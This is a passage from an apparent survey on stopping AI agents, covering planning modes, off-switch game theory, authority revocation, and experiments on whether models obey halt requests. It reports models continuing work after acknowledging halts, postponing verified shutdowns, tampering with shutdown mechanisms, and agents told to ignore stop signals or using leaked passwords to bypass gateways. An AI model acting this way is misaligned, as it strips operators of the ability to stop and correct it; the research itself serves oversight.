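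The perfect predictions add little to this, because the formal description leaves out the hard part. It treats each file-changing action as a named action that planning mode forbids, whereas the real extension has to work out from the text of a shell command whether the command would create a file. The description has no rules for doing this, so it can't be used to predict which commands the extension would misjudge. Ji computed every prediction twice, by applying the rules directly and with a logic-programming solver, but both methods started from the same description. Their agreement is evidence that the computation was right, but it doesn't show that the description is complete. Ji claims only that the models predicted what happened in these local tests.

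A stronger test would use hundreds of commands that change files in less obvious ways, such as search tools with a delete option or build scripts that download code. It would also include a model that keeps trying after a refusal, because Ji ran fixed sequences of operations.

Another Pi test is relevant to planners that work by leaving tools off the list. Ji set up a search tool that was not on Pi's list of tools the model could call directly. Pi blocked a direct call to it but let another tool call it internally, as its settings allowed. The search tool was harmless, but a planner with no writing tool on its list could likewise write through a listed tool that calls one. Whoever writes the list therefore has to know what other tools each listed tool can call.

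### Leaving the mode

Planning ends when someone lets the agent act, and how much protection the plan provides depends on how they do so. In Claude Code, the person reads the plan and can approve it, ask for changes, or edit it before approving. Approval also sets the permission mode for the work that follows. With one option, the person approves each edit. Another switches to auto mode, where the classifier reviews actions, or to automatic approval of edits if auto mode is unavailable. If the person started the session with bypass mode enabled, this second option switches to bypass mode instead.

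One click can therefore approve a plan and give the agent more freedom than it had before planning. Someone who had been reviewing every edit will no longer see each one after choosing auto mode. Soldani advises readers to treat approving a plan as separate from permitting any method, and to check that they end up in the mode they intended.

The controls can also be confusing. Shift+Tab normally switches Claude Code to its next mode, so pressing it during planning leaves plan mode without approving anything. If the approval prompt is open, Shift+Tab approves the plan, and the agent starts editing. To leave without approving while the prompt is open, a person must press Esc first.

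Products also differ in whether a typed request can end planning. Anthropic says that users cannot change Claude's permission mode by asking it in the chat. Google lets users ask Gemini CLI to "stop planning", and approving a plan also ends plan mode and starts the work. A typed request is convenient, but the harness must confirm that it came from the user and not from a file the agent was reading.

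Soldani reports that Claude Code restores plan mode, but not bypass mode, when someone resumes a terminal session. For new sessions, a team can make plan mode the default for a project, but according to Anthropic this applies only in the terminal. The VS Code extension ignores the project's setting, so a colleague who opens the same project there may start in auto mode.

After a person approves a plan, little makes the agent follow it. In OpenDev, the main agent works through the steps with its full set of tools. If something unexpected happens, such as a failed test that reveals a deeper problem, the agent can call the Planner again for a revised plan, but it can also carry on. Neither Bui nor Anthropic describes a step in which the harness compares later tool calls with the plan. Claude Code's classifier may block actions that go well beyond the request, but that is a looser test than checking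 them against the plan. The approved plan is therefore an instruction to the model, with the same weakness as an instruction not to write.

A harness could enforce at least part of a plan. OpenDev's plans already list the files to modify and create, so a runtime check could refuse writes to any other file. In the customer database example, the person might approve a list of 40 pairs of records, and the merge tool could accept only those pairs. But agents learn things as they work, and if every unforeseen step needed a new approval, people would probably approve too quickly or turn the check off.

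Claude Code users can set up something similar by hand. One of its modes runs only the tools that the user has approved beforehand and denies the rest. In Anthropic's example, the agent can read files and run one test command. This limits what the agent can do, but not how often or in what order, and the test command may run a lot of code.

Circumstances may also change between approval and execution. An employee might correct one of the 40 pairs by hand while the plan is waiting for review. An optional plugin for DeepSeek Harness, from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, refuses a write to a file that has changed since the agent last read it. In another of Ji's tests, the harness refused the agent's write to a file that something else had altered, then allowed it once the agent had read the file again. When Ji unloaded the plugin, the harness allowed a write to a changed file without a fresh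 read. The plugin protects against overwriting someone else's change, but it does not prompt anyone to reconsider the plan.

People can also switch an agent back to planning mode mid-task, as the mildest step of a staged stop. Calls that are already running continue, as they do after a halt, so a merge script started a minute earlier keeps merging records while the agent writes its next plan.

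## What theory says about stopping an agent

Researchers have separately studied two problems with stopping an agent. Work in game theory and reinforcement learning covers when an agent would gain by avoiding its off switch. More recent work in computer security covers how to withdraw an agent's authority from everything it has started. For example, a merge script that is already running will continue whether or not the agent accepts the stop.

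### When it pays to defer

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot with three choices: it can act at once, bypassing the person who holds its off switch; switch itself off; or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to do what is best for the person but is unsure how much the person would value the action.

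Suppose the agent tidying the customer database is about to merge a batch of records. The merge is worth +10 to the company with probability 0.6 and −15 with probability 0.4.

- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 15 = 0.
- Switching off is worth 0.
- Deferring to a person who knows the value is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Deferring is worth more because the person blocks the merge only when it would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the incentive to defer as the value of deferring minus the value of the better alternative:

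Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

Here U is the value of the action to the person, and π(U) is the probability that the person allows it. If the person allows exactly the actions that do no harm, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the agent thinks the action could either help or harm the person. The same reasoning shows that free information can't make a rational decision worse on average.

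The advantage of deferring shrinks as the agent becomes more confident. The table keeps the same two payoffs and varies the probability that the merge is good. Its last column shows the human error rate at which deferring stops being worthwhile, assuming the person makes the wrong choice equally often for good and bad merges.

| Probability that the merge is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to someone who never errs | Advantage of deferring | Error rate that removes it |
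|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 7.5 | 9 | 1.5 | 14% |
| 0.99 | 9.75 | 9.9 | 0.15 | 1.5% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 | any error |

An agent that is certain about what a person wants gains nothing by deferring to them, and does worse if the person might err. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not offer the toddler an off switch. Their own model of human error is more optimistic than the one in the table, because people in it make mistakes less often when more is at stake.

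The agent must also treat the person's decision as evidence about the action. If the person pressed the switch at random, an agent that waited would sometimes act and sometimes be switched off, which on average is never better than choosing the better of the two outright.

People are meant to press an emergency stop without first working out which agent is at fault, so they will often stop harmless actions. These stops count as errors in the game, and a confident agent that followed the formula could then have a reason to bypass the switch. The game therefore gives a better argument for deferring to someone who has read a plan than to someone who is panicking. An enforced stop avoids the problem because it does not depend on the agent's calculation.

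The game also omits any penalty for asking questions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that an agent that is too uncertain will keep asking and be too inefficient to be useful. If each question reduced the company's payoff by 0.5 in the example, deferring would still be worthwhile at a probability of 0.9 but not at 0.99.

### Learning from interruptions

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studies whether repeated interruptions teach a learning agent to avoid them. In its example, a warehouse robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it gets no reward. The average reward for trying to carry in a box is now 0.5, less than for sorting, so the robot learns to stay indoors, which nobody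 intended.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) treats an interruption as a temporary override of the agent's choices instead of as part of its task. An agent is safely interruptible if, despite the overrides, its own policy approaches the one that would be best if nobody interrupted it again.

Whether an agent can be interrupted without learning to avoid interruption depends on its learning algorithm. Q-learning, a standard method, estimates the value of an action by assuming that the agent will take the best available action next, even if an interruption then forces a different one. Sarsa, a related method, uses the next action actually taken, so forced shutdowns lower its estimates of the actions that led to them. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions and show that a simple change makes Sarsa safely interruptible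 too.

In one constructed case, an agent learns to avoid interruption. It can take a route that gives a reward of 0.9 at every step, or a second route that gives 1 but passes through a state where an interruption can force a step with no reward. Each step's reward counts half as much as the previous step's, so without interruptions the routes are worth 1.8 and 2. If at least half the interruptions take effect, the second route is worth at most 1.75. An agent that takes interruptions into account then always chooses the first route and is never interrupted.

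The proof for Q-learning assumes a finite number of situations, each reachable from every other, bounded rewards, and learning rates that shrink at a suitable pace. The agent must try every action in every situation infinitely often. Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the designer has given the agent a correct reward function.

Because the agent must keep exploring, some presses of the button must fail during learning. In one schedule that satisfies the proof, a press at step t takes effect with probability 1 − c/log t, where c is a constant no larger than 1. With c = 1, about 7% of presses would still fail after a million steps. A smaller c makes failures rarer. However, the guarantee covers what the agent eventually learns, while an operator needs each press to work. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends safe interruptibility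 to several agents that learn together.

### Why this doesn't predict what a language model will do

In the off-switch game, the agent's behaviour follows from a goal and a set of probabilities that the designer gives it. Nobody writes either into a language model. Its next tool call depends on its training and on the text in its context, which may include both an instruction to finish the job and a notice to stop. The model might obey the notice because its training rewarded following instructions, or it might miss it. If asked, the model could estimate how likely the merge is to be good, but that estimate need not determine what it does next.

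The theorem on safe interruptibility is about learning, but a deployed model's weights normally stay fixed during a session, so a stop can affect its later choices in that session only through the text the model reads. The theorem also fits the training of language models poorly, because a model rarely sees the same long conversation twice, let alone infinitely often. The warehouse problem could still arise in training if stopped runs earned less reward, so developers have reason to check for it. But experiments are needed to find out whether a particular model obeys a stop.

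Both theories also assume that a stop works completely once it takes effect. In the off-switch game, switching the agent off is worth 0. But if the agent has already queued a harmful deletion, the outcome could still be −15 after the agent is off.

### Who loses authority

Agents can give other agents permission to act, so withdrawing one permission may affect many of them. Suppose a company has the following chains of authority:

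- The sales manager authorises the tidying agent.
- The billing manager authorises an invoicing agent.
- The tidying agent and the invoicing agent each authorise a shared database worker.
- The database worker authorises a mailer, which sends emails to customers.
- The tidying agent also authorises an archiving agent, which another company runs.

The sales manager now withdraws the tidying agent's authority. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose a rule for who should lose authority when someone withdraws one link, or edge, in such a graph. An agent loses it if every chain from a trusted starting point, here a manager, to that agent used the link:

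T = reach(G) ∖ reach(G ∖ {e})

G is the graph, e is the withdrawn link, and reach(G) is everyone a chain can reach. The formula takes everyone who had authority before the withdrawal and removes those who still have it afterwards. In the example, the tidying and archiving agents lose their authority, but the database worker and the mailer keep theirs because the billing manager's chain still reaches them.

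Simpler methods stop too many agents or too few. If the company revokes everything below the tidying agent, it also stops the worker and the mailer, which stops invoicing. If it revokes only the agents in its own registry, it misses the archiving agent.

A program can also miss agents that lose authority when two links are withdrawn at once. Suppose the company decides the database worker is faulty and withdraws both links to it. Either link alone is enough to keep the worker authorised, so a program that calculates the effect of each withdrawal separately reports that no agent loses authority. The program has to remove both links before it searches the graph. In tests on random graphs, Liu and colleagues found that combining separate calculations missed at least one agent that had lost authority in about 21% of the sampled cases.

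They also ran 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, a framework for building agents, 20 times each. In 13 of the 25, at least one agent was shared, meaning it had more than one parent. They then selected 320 withdrawals that left a shared agent with another source of authority. Their rule kept the agent authorised all 320 times, while revoking everything below the link never did. This result follows from the definitions, so it mainly confirms that the software works. The number of shared agents is more informative, although the researchers designed the workflows.

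The rule assumes that authority from either parent is enough. If the company required approval from both managers, losing either approval should stop the worker. Applying the rule also requires complete, authentic records of the links and withdrawals. The rule doesn't cover how agents learn of a withdrawal.

### What happens to work already under way

The database worker keeps its authority, but it may still be holding a deletion that the tidying agent requested. To handle this, the protocol by Zhu and Wang records which authority each job is using, and it doesn't let a job continue just because another valid source of authority is available.

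The shutdown begins with a cut, which retires the sales manager's authorisation in a central ledger and prevents anyone from issuing new permissions under it. Each service that can carry out actions then installs a fence, a check that rejects further actions under the retired authorisation. Between the cut and the fence, a service may still accept actions under that authorisation, and the protocol requires a receipt for each one.

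If the billing manager also has a valid reason to want a job done, the worker can move that job to the billing manager's authority, but this needs a new authorisation decision for exactly the same remaining work. The worker can't just relabel the tidying agent's deletion as an invoicing task.

The protocol also has to track messages between services. One service might report an empty queue just before sending a job, and another might report an empty queue just before receiving it. Both reports are true even though the job is still on its way. Zhu and Wang therefore require a matching record of how each message ended before the protocol certifies quiescence.

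Their 17 test cases include a direct comparison of these steps. A late action still went through in both cases that used only cancellation and in the one case that used a cut without a fence. The service rejected the late action in the two cases that used both a cut and a fence. The fence also worked in one test with a restart and another with an out-of-date process. The tests ran locally, with harmless records standing in for real effects. They support the claim that the fence is what blocks late work, but they do not show that commercial services can install one.

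The certificate depends on a complete list of the services and channels the retired authority can reach, reliable records of which authority each job uses, and fences that hold after a crash. It covers only future actions under one authorisation, so the invoicing agent can keep working.

### A global halt on the same graph

If the company presses its global halt instead, nobody has to work out who authorised whom. The company's gate refuses new calls from the tidying agent, the invoicing agent, the worker and the mailer. It refuses the archiving agent's calls only if they pass through it, which is unlikely if another company runs that agent on its own systems.

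The halt interrupts invoicing as well as the faulty merges. It also stops the deletion if the worker still needs to make a tool call to carry it out. Once the database has queued the deletion, only a fence at the database can stop it.

A halt also leaves the links in place, so when someone lifts it, the tidying agent has the same authority as before and can resume the merges. During the halt, the company could withdraw the sales manager's authorisation and deal with the queued deletion before letting the other agents continue. It would then not have to analyse the graph while the agents are still changing records.

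### When a revocation has only been received

A company with several gateways must also find out whether each one has applied the revocation. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) divides the process into six stages. The issuer records the revocation, a sender queues it, and a receiver acknowledges it and then stores it. Every gateway then enforces it, and finally someone checks that no forbidden effect occurs during a set period.

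Two cases show why the first four stages are not enough. In both, the receiver acknowledges and stores the revocation. In the first case, every gateway then blocks the agent, but in the second, the message never reaches one of the gateways, which keeps letting calls through. Anyone who sees only those four stages sees the same evidence in both cases and cannot tell whether the revocation worked.

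Liu and colleagues reproduced this failure on 16 cloud machines, with two receivers each responsible for four of the eight gateways. A network rule cut one receiver off from its gateways but left everything else working. In each of 30 rounds, the receiver reported success and stored the revocation, yet 112 of 225 calls went through and took effect. A second deployment gave the same result. No calls went through when delivery worked normally or after the researchers repaired the connection.

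The failure rate of almost 50% comes from the design, because the isolated gateways handled 112 of the 225 calls. It doesn't measure how often such faults happen in practice.

The researchers also tested an existing benchmark agent, running on gpt-4.1-mini, on ten file and database tasks, twice under each condition. They revoked its authority after its first tool call. When delivery worked, the agent made 31 more calls across 17 of the 20 runs, and the gateways refused them all. With the fault, it made 344 more calls, all of which went through, and 145 of them changed files or the database. The refused agent seems to have stopped quickly, averaging fewer than two further calls in the runs where it tried again. This is limited evidence about whether agents keep trying after a refusal, because it comes from one model that completed few of the tasks.

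The sender may not resend the message automatically. In the system the researchers used, the sender stopped treating a revocation as pending once the receiver acknowledged it. A repair therefore has to start from a missing confirmation from a gateway.

Even confirmations from every gateway can arrive after a forbidden call has taken effect. Liu and colleagues built a monitor that combines the confirmations with separate checks of the files and database. They tested it on eight cases, only one of which was a completed revocation. Relying on the receiver's storage meant wrongly counting the other seven as complete, and relying on the gateways' confirmations gave the wrong answer in five cases. The monitor made no errors, but the researchers had designed it around the kinds of failure that appeared in the tests. Its results apply only to the gateways, calls and period that someone registers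 with it.

The same reasoning applies to a halt button. Showing "halted" as soon as a server accepts the request could mislead the operator. Showing "7 of 8 gateways confirmed" would let them see that one gateway still needs checking.

### Authority that outlives its task

The fewer permissions an agent holds when someone presses stop, the fewer have to be revoked. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes PORTICO, a system that gives a coding agent temporary permissions and removes them when the part of the task that needs them ends.

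In one example, an agent adds a timeout setting to one source file and then needs to update a second. PORTICO checks the request against rules written before the task began. If the rules allow it, the agent receives a handle, a temporary reference that lets it read or edit the second file. When the tests pass, PORTICO withdraws the handle. The agent may remember the file's name, but it cannot reuse the handle. Nor can it keep its access by claiming that the work is unfinished, because only trusted events, such as a test result or a person's approval, can change its permissions.

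Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that granted the same permissions at the same points but never withdrew them. Both versions did equally well on the tasks. After the permissions should have ended, PORTICO rejected all ten attempts to reuse them, and the other version allowed all ten. In a separate test of six forbidden writes, none succeeded under PORTICO and all succeeded under the other version. The comparison isolates the effect of withdrawing permissions, but the number of attempts is small.

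The guarantee also depends on how well the rules are written. PORTICO will allow calls it should block if the rules are too permissive, and rules that are too strict will keep the agent from finishing legitimate work. The tested system handled requests one at a time. If several ran in parallel, permission could be withdrawn after the check but before the call took effect, and the call could still go through, as can happen with a halt flag. The software can prevent this by checking the permission again immediately before the effect or by making sure that the withdrawal and the call cannot overlap.

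### Effects outside the mediated interface

All of these security guarantees assume complete mediation. Suppose the database worker finds an administrator's password in a configuration file and connects to the database directly. Even if the company correctly calculates that the worker has lost its authority, and every gateway confirms the revocation, the worker can still use the password to access the database.

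How much this matters depends on where the company puts its checks. The direct connection bypasses a gateway. A fence inside the database can block the deletion, but only if the database can identify the request as the worker's, which it can't do if people and agents share one password. PORTICO would not help either, because its guarantees exclude tools that bypass its interface.

An independent check of the database might reveal the deletion, but only after it has happened. To prevent it, the company would have to give each agent its own credentials and make the database refuse the shared password. It would also have to find the other places where an agent could get access. The proofs assume that this work is already done.

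## Experiments that ask a running agent to stop

Anyone who can add text to an agent's context can ask it to stop. Experimenters can separately test whether the agent notices the request, by checking if it mentions it, and whether the agent obeys, by checking if it makes any more tool calls. A more prominent message may help if the model overlooks requests, but not if it reads the request and finishes the job anyway.

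### Asking before the work begins

Munirathinam tested requests to stop when an agent connects to a server and when it is partway through a task. In the connection test, the agent had to find out how much disk space the server had free. As it connected, it saw a notice prohibiting automated access. Its login worked, so it could have ignored the notice and carried on.

Agents withdrew in 66 of 80 trials. GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each withdrew in all 20 of their trials, GPT-4o in 15 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 11. Without the notice, agents completed the check in 98 of 100 trials, so the notice caused the withdrawals. Munirathinam leaves a fifth model, Llama-3.3-70B, out of the total because in most of its trials it produced garbled output and never connected. It received the notice in only three trials and withdrew in none of them.

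The agents could tell the prohibition from milder notices. None withdrew in the 176 trials where the notice was only a request to slow down or a piece of advice. But they didn't follow the milder notices either. The request to slow down had no measurable effect, and in 100 trials no agent passed the advice on to its operator.

In a smaller test, the agent's instructions said that the server's owner had authorised the check. GPT-4o then went ahead in four of five trials, while GPT-4o-mini and Claude Code still withdrew every time. GPT-4o was arguably right if the owner had given permission. Whether an agent should obey a request depends on who sent it, which these agents could not find out.

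### Noticing without obeying

In the mid-task test, Munirathinam asked agents to check a server's disk, memory, load and busiest processes, then write a summary. After its first or second command, each agent received a halt, an instruction to issue no more commands. The halt appeared at the end of the command's output in half the trials and as a message in the conversation in the other half. The table gives the combined results for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

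| Where the halt appeared | Agent acknowledged it | Agent stopped | Further commands, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command output | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | about 2.5 |
| Conversation | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | about 2.5 |

Moving the stop request into the conversation made the agents notice it but no more likely to obey it. They ran their remaining commands, wrote the summary, and only then mentioned that someone had asked them to stop, sometimes with an apology.

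The count of acknowledgements is based on the agent's final message, so an agent that noticed the halt but didn't mention it there would count as not noticing. The count of stops is harder to dispute. Munirathinam concedes that an agent with two harmless commands left might be finishing up rather than defying the halt, and that the measure counts both as failures. But stopping a read-only health check partway leaves nothing half done, so these agents didn't need to run more commands to reach a safe state.

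Gemini 2.5 Flash responded to the halt far more often than GPT-4o-mini. When Munirathinam put the halt in Gemini's command output, on the same server and with the same task, Gemini acknowledged it in 19 of 20 trials and stopped in 16, so it carried on after acknowledging the halt in at least three. GPT-4o-mini, tested again alongside it, neither acknowledged the halt nor stopped in any of 20 trials. The small number of trials leaves the true stopping rates uncertain, but the 95% intervals are far apart (56% to 94% for Gemini and 0% to 17% for GPT-4o-mini).

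The two models ranked in the opposite order in the connection test, where GPT-4o-mini always withdrew and Gemini withdrew only about half the time. An operator therefore can't assume that an agent that respects a "keep out" notice will also stop when asked. The notices in the two tests also gave different reasons, so timing may not fully explain the reversal.

A further experiment used a simulated task and six models, with 20 trials each. The agents stopped in 28 of 120 trials, or 23%. That average describes none of them well, because Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped every time and the other five models together stopped in 8 of 100 trials. The five included Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-4.1. Across the 120 trials, the agents took 195 actions after the halt. (With the interceptor, they took none.)

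These experiments separate noticing a stop instruction from obeying it more clearly than any others here, but they are small. One person designed and ran them and published them as a preprint. The tasks were short and harmless, and most of the models are now old. A model might be more likely to stop when it is deleting records than when it is reading memory usage, or it might be more likely to continue so that it can finish a half-done job.

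### What current models do

Newer models obey far more often, at least when their harness tells them in advance how to handle a stop. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) cut off recordings of agents at work at chosen points, inserted a request to shut down, and observed what the model did next. They used 50 tasks or sessions each from SWE-bench Verified (bugs in open-source software), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and SWE-chat (real developers' sessions with coding agents). They tested seven models with six wordings of the request at ten points in each recording, for a total of 63,000 tests.

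The harness told each model who its trusted operator was and gave it four options. The model could stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse, or ask the harness to check the operator's digital signature on the request. Biyani and colleagues counted a response as non-compliant if the model postponed, refused or tried to continue the task.

By this measure, models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% on all three.

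Biyani and colleagues also ran the same requests as plain text, with no trusted operator and no signature to check. In another set of runs without signatures, they hid a stop request inside a file or query result that the agent read during its task. The agent should ignore this request and carry on, because anyone might have written it. The table gives all three results for Terminal-Bench.

| Model | Failed to stop, signature available | Failed to stop, plain text | Stopped for a planted request |
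|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |

The plain-text column is closest to Munirathinam's halts. Even Qwen stopped about half the time, whereas GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini never did. This suggests that models have improved, but the tasks and wordings differ too much to say by how much.

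The results in the signature column are much better, but the signature may not be the only reason. In those tests the model had also read instructions about shutdowns and received a short reminder with each request, which would make the request easier to notice. In 77% of the non-compliant responses from the plain-text runs on the two benchmarks, the model continued the task without postponing or refusing. Some of those models may have overlooked the request, and others may have read it and ignored it. A test that gave the model the instructions and the reminder but no signature would help separate these explanations.

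In some of the failures, the model noticed the stop request and did not obey it. On SWE-chat, 61% of the non-compliant responses came after the model had asked for a signature check and the harness had confirmed that the request was genuine. These made up under 1% of all SWE-chat tests. In one case on SWE-bench, Kimi verified a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because a finished fix had not yet been submitted.

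In about a fifth of the non-compliant responses on SWE-chat, the model agreed to stop and did not ask for a delay, but chose the option to postpone. This looks more like confusion about the controls than resistance. The harness could handle these cases by ending the loop once the model agrees to stop.

### Why models carry on

A second model sorted the non-compliant responses by the reason the agent gave. On Terminal-Bench, the agent called the request suspicious in 39% of these responses and put its task first in another 22%. Most of the responses citing suspicion came from Qwen, which rarely used the signature check that could have shown whether the request was genuine. On SWE-bench, the agent gave no reason in just over half of the non-compliant responses. Biyani and colleagues point out that a stated reason may not be the real one.

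Whether agents stop depends partly on how the request is worded. In the plain-text runs, agents that were warned they had nearly used up their token budget and then ordered to stop failed to do so 21% of the time on SWE-bench and 31% on Terminal-Bench. When the order was attributed to a human overseer, they failed to stop 1% and 3% of the time. Some models treated the budget warning as a deadline. Kimi wrote in one run, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

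No wording was worst everywhere, so telling agents that a person wants them to stop, without mentioning budgets, may not always work best. On SWE-chat, where the signature was available, the least effective request was a plain, polite instruction to stop now, which is also what a person is most likely to type. Qwen failed to obey it 18% of the time.

The timing of the request also had no consistent effect. On SWE-bench, the failure rate rose from 0.3% near the start of a recording to 1.2% near the end, where more models' responses included the claim that the work was nearly finished. On Terminal-Bench, the failure rate peaked in the middle. Qwen's rate there fell from 22% at the start to 3% at the end, mainly because its responses showed less suspicion of the request.

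A low failure rate in these tests means the model usually chose to stop when asked once. On the two benchmarks, the harness blocked any command the model proposed, and a decision to stop did not shut anything down. The tests therefore don't show whether an agent would stay stopped, or what would happen to a command already running.

Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Biyani and colleagues asked two other models to estimate the probability that each transcript came from an evaluation. Their estimates for the benchmark transcripts averaged about 0.95 or higher once the transcripts included the shutdown request. The average for SWE-chat was 0.79, close to the 0.81 the same judges gave to transcripts from real use. SWE-chat is therefore the more realistic test, though the judges' estimates don't establish what the tested models suspected.

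The tests begin when the agent receives a request to stop, so an agent that prevented its operator from sending that request would pass. In separate experiments that Perez reviews, some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, even when instructed to allow shutdown.

The seven models did not include GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra stays within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol and received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. These results are encouraging, but an agent can stay within its scope and still finish a task after someone asks it to stop.

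### Real and planted stops

An attacker who can stop an agent by putting a line of text in a file can disrupt a company's work with almost no effort. This is a form of prompt injection, in which hostile text is disguised as an instruction in something the agent reads. Developers train models to resist prompt injection, but a genuine stop instruction that arrives in a tool result looks much like an injected one.

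Obeying genuine stop requests can conflict with ignoring planted ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 96% of the plain-text requests on Terminal-Bench, but it also stopped for 26 of the 32 planted ones. Fable 5 stopped for one planted request but ignored 23% of the genuine ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro did fairly well on both, so the trade-off isn't strict. Each model was tested on only 32 planted requests, 20 of them in code files, so differences between models with similar results could be chance.

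OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of prompt injections placed in third-party content in one internal test, compared with 96.23% before. Training a model to resist these injections might also lead it to ignore a server's request to stop. Operators who rely on such requests would have to test this for each model. They could also send genuine halts through a channel that outsiders can't write to, instead of putting them in tool results.

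### Stopping an agent that belongs to someone else

The owner of a website may want to stop a stranger's agent that is collecting personal data or posting abuse. The owner can't access the agent's harness or credentials, but the agent reads the site's pages. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2025) presents KILLBENCH, a benchmark that measures whether a signal in a page can make such an agent halt. Its current version tests models from 2026.

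The benchmark has 550 harmful tasks in eight categories, including harassment, misinformation and scanning a site for security flaws. The researchers phrased these tasks to avoid a model's usual refusals, so that the agent would get far enough to see the signal. Another 250 tasks are harmless and test how the signal affects legitimate agents. All the tasks run on copies of websites in a closed environment.

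A stop signal can fail because the agent never sees it or because the agent sees it and continues. Lee and colleagues make sure every agent receives the signal by placing it in the second page that every agent visits. The halt rates therefore measure how often agents obey a signal they have received, and they are an upper limit on the rates a website could expect.

The researchers compared four kinds of signal: a direct command to stop, a text that an automated search selected because it worked on many models, a legal notice about unauthorised access, and a string of characters optimised against one small model. The table gives the percentage of runs that halted the first time the agent encountered the signal, excluding runs in which the model had already refused the task.

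| Model | Command | Selected text | Legal notice | Optimised string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 83% | 73% | 11% |
| Grok 4.3 | 89% | 74% | 28% | 5% |
| Qwen 3.6 | 45% | 48% | 14% | 2% |
| Gemma 4 | 20% | 22% | 3% | 1% |

Whether an agent stops depends at least as much on its model as on the signal. One command stops nearly every GPT-5.2 agent but only one in five Gemma agents, and a website's owner usually doesn't know which model a visiting agent uses.

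Some of these agents might have stopped anyway. With no signal in the page, 62% of GPT-5.2's runs and about 40% of Qwen's ended in a refusal. But for each of the three more effective kinds of signal, GPT-5.2's reasoning cited the signal in at least 90% of the halts, so most of those halts were probably responses to it.

Whoever runs a malicious agent can make it much harder to stop by telling it beforehand to ignore such signals. This instruction cut the command's halt rate from 97% to 20% for GPT-5.2 and from 89% to 6% for Grok. The selected text's halt rate on Grok fell less, from 74% to 32%. Since an attacker can easily add this instruction, the lower figures better indicate how the signals would work against someone who expects them.

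Lee and colleagues also tested a version of Qwen 3.5 with its safety training removed. It never refused a task on its own, but the command stopped it in 36% of runs, the selected text in 39%, and the legal notice in 0.2%. Removing a model's safety training can apparently make it disregard legal notices while it still follows instructions that it finds in a web page.

### The cost to legitimate agents

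A signal that stops every agent would prevent all the harmful tasks but make the site useless to agents doing harmless ones. The next table shows GPT-5.2's halt rates on both kinds of task. These rates are lower than those above because they average over three versions of the agent, including the one told to ignore signals, and count runs in which the agent refused before reaching the signal.

| Signal | Harmful tasks halted | Harmless tasks completed |
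|---|---|---|
| None | not applicable | 79% |
| Command | 53% | 1% |
| Selected text | 50% | 22% |
| Legal notice | 32% | 2% |
| Optimised string | 6% | 48% |

The command and the legal notice stop almost any agent that reads them, whatever it is doing. The selected text does better at sparing legitimate agents, probably because the search favoured wordings that lead the model to judge its task illegitimate, but it still prevents them from completing most of their work. The optimised string stops hardly any harmful tasks but causes many harmless ones to fail, so a failed task doesn't always mean the agent chose to halt.

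Lee and colleagues suggest placing stop signals only on pages where an agent could do serious damage, such as payment forms and bulk exports. This would interrupt fewer legitimate agents, but one that needs to make a payment would still stop.

The researchers ran each combination of model, agent and signal once, and measured the disruption to harmless tasks only on GPT-5.2. They recorded whether agents halted rather than how much harm they did, and an agent that halts may already have copied some of the data, while one that continues may fail at the task for other reasons. The result for legitimate agents is still clear, because the drop from 79% to 1% is far too large to be due to chance in a single run.

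A company has little use for these signals to stop its own agents, since it controls the harness. A website can use them, at best, in addition to refusing the agent's requests on the server, which doesn't depend on the model.

### Users who change their minds

People interrupt agents far more often to correct them than to shut them down, and a correction requires the agent to keep working with a different goal. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) introduces InterruptBench, which tests this on 165 web tasks, such as shopping and finding a route on a map. The agent starts with an incomplete or mistaken request. At a set point, by default 60% of the length of an uninterrupted run, the user adds a requirement, corrects an error or withdraws a detail. Withdrawing a detail leaves the rest of the task in place, so none of these interruptions cancels the task.

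When the user added a requirement mid-task, Claude Opus 4.5 went on to complete 55% of the tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 44% and Mistral Large 3 about 23%. Most of the successes came within ten actions of the interruption. Opus completed only 13% of the same tasks when it never received the added requirement, so it clearly used many of the additions. That comparison doesn't show how many failures the interruption caused, because an agent given the full request at the start might also have failed some of these tasks.

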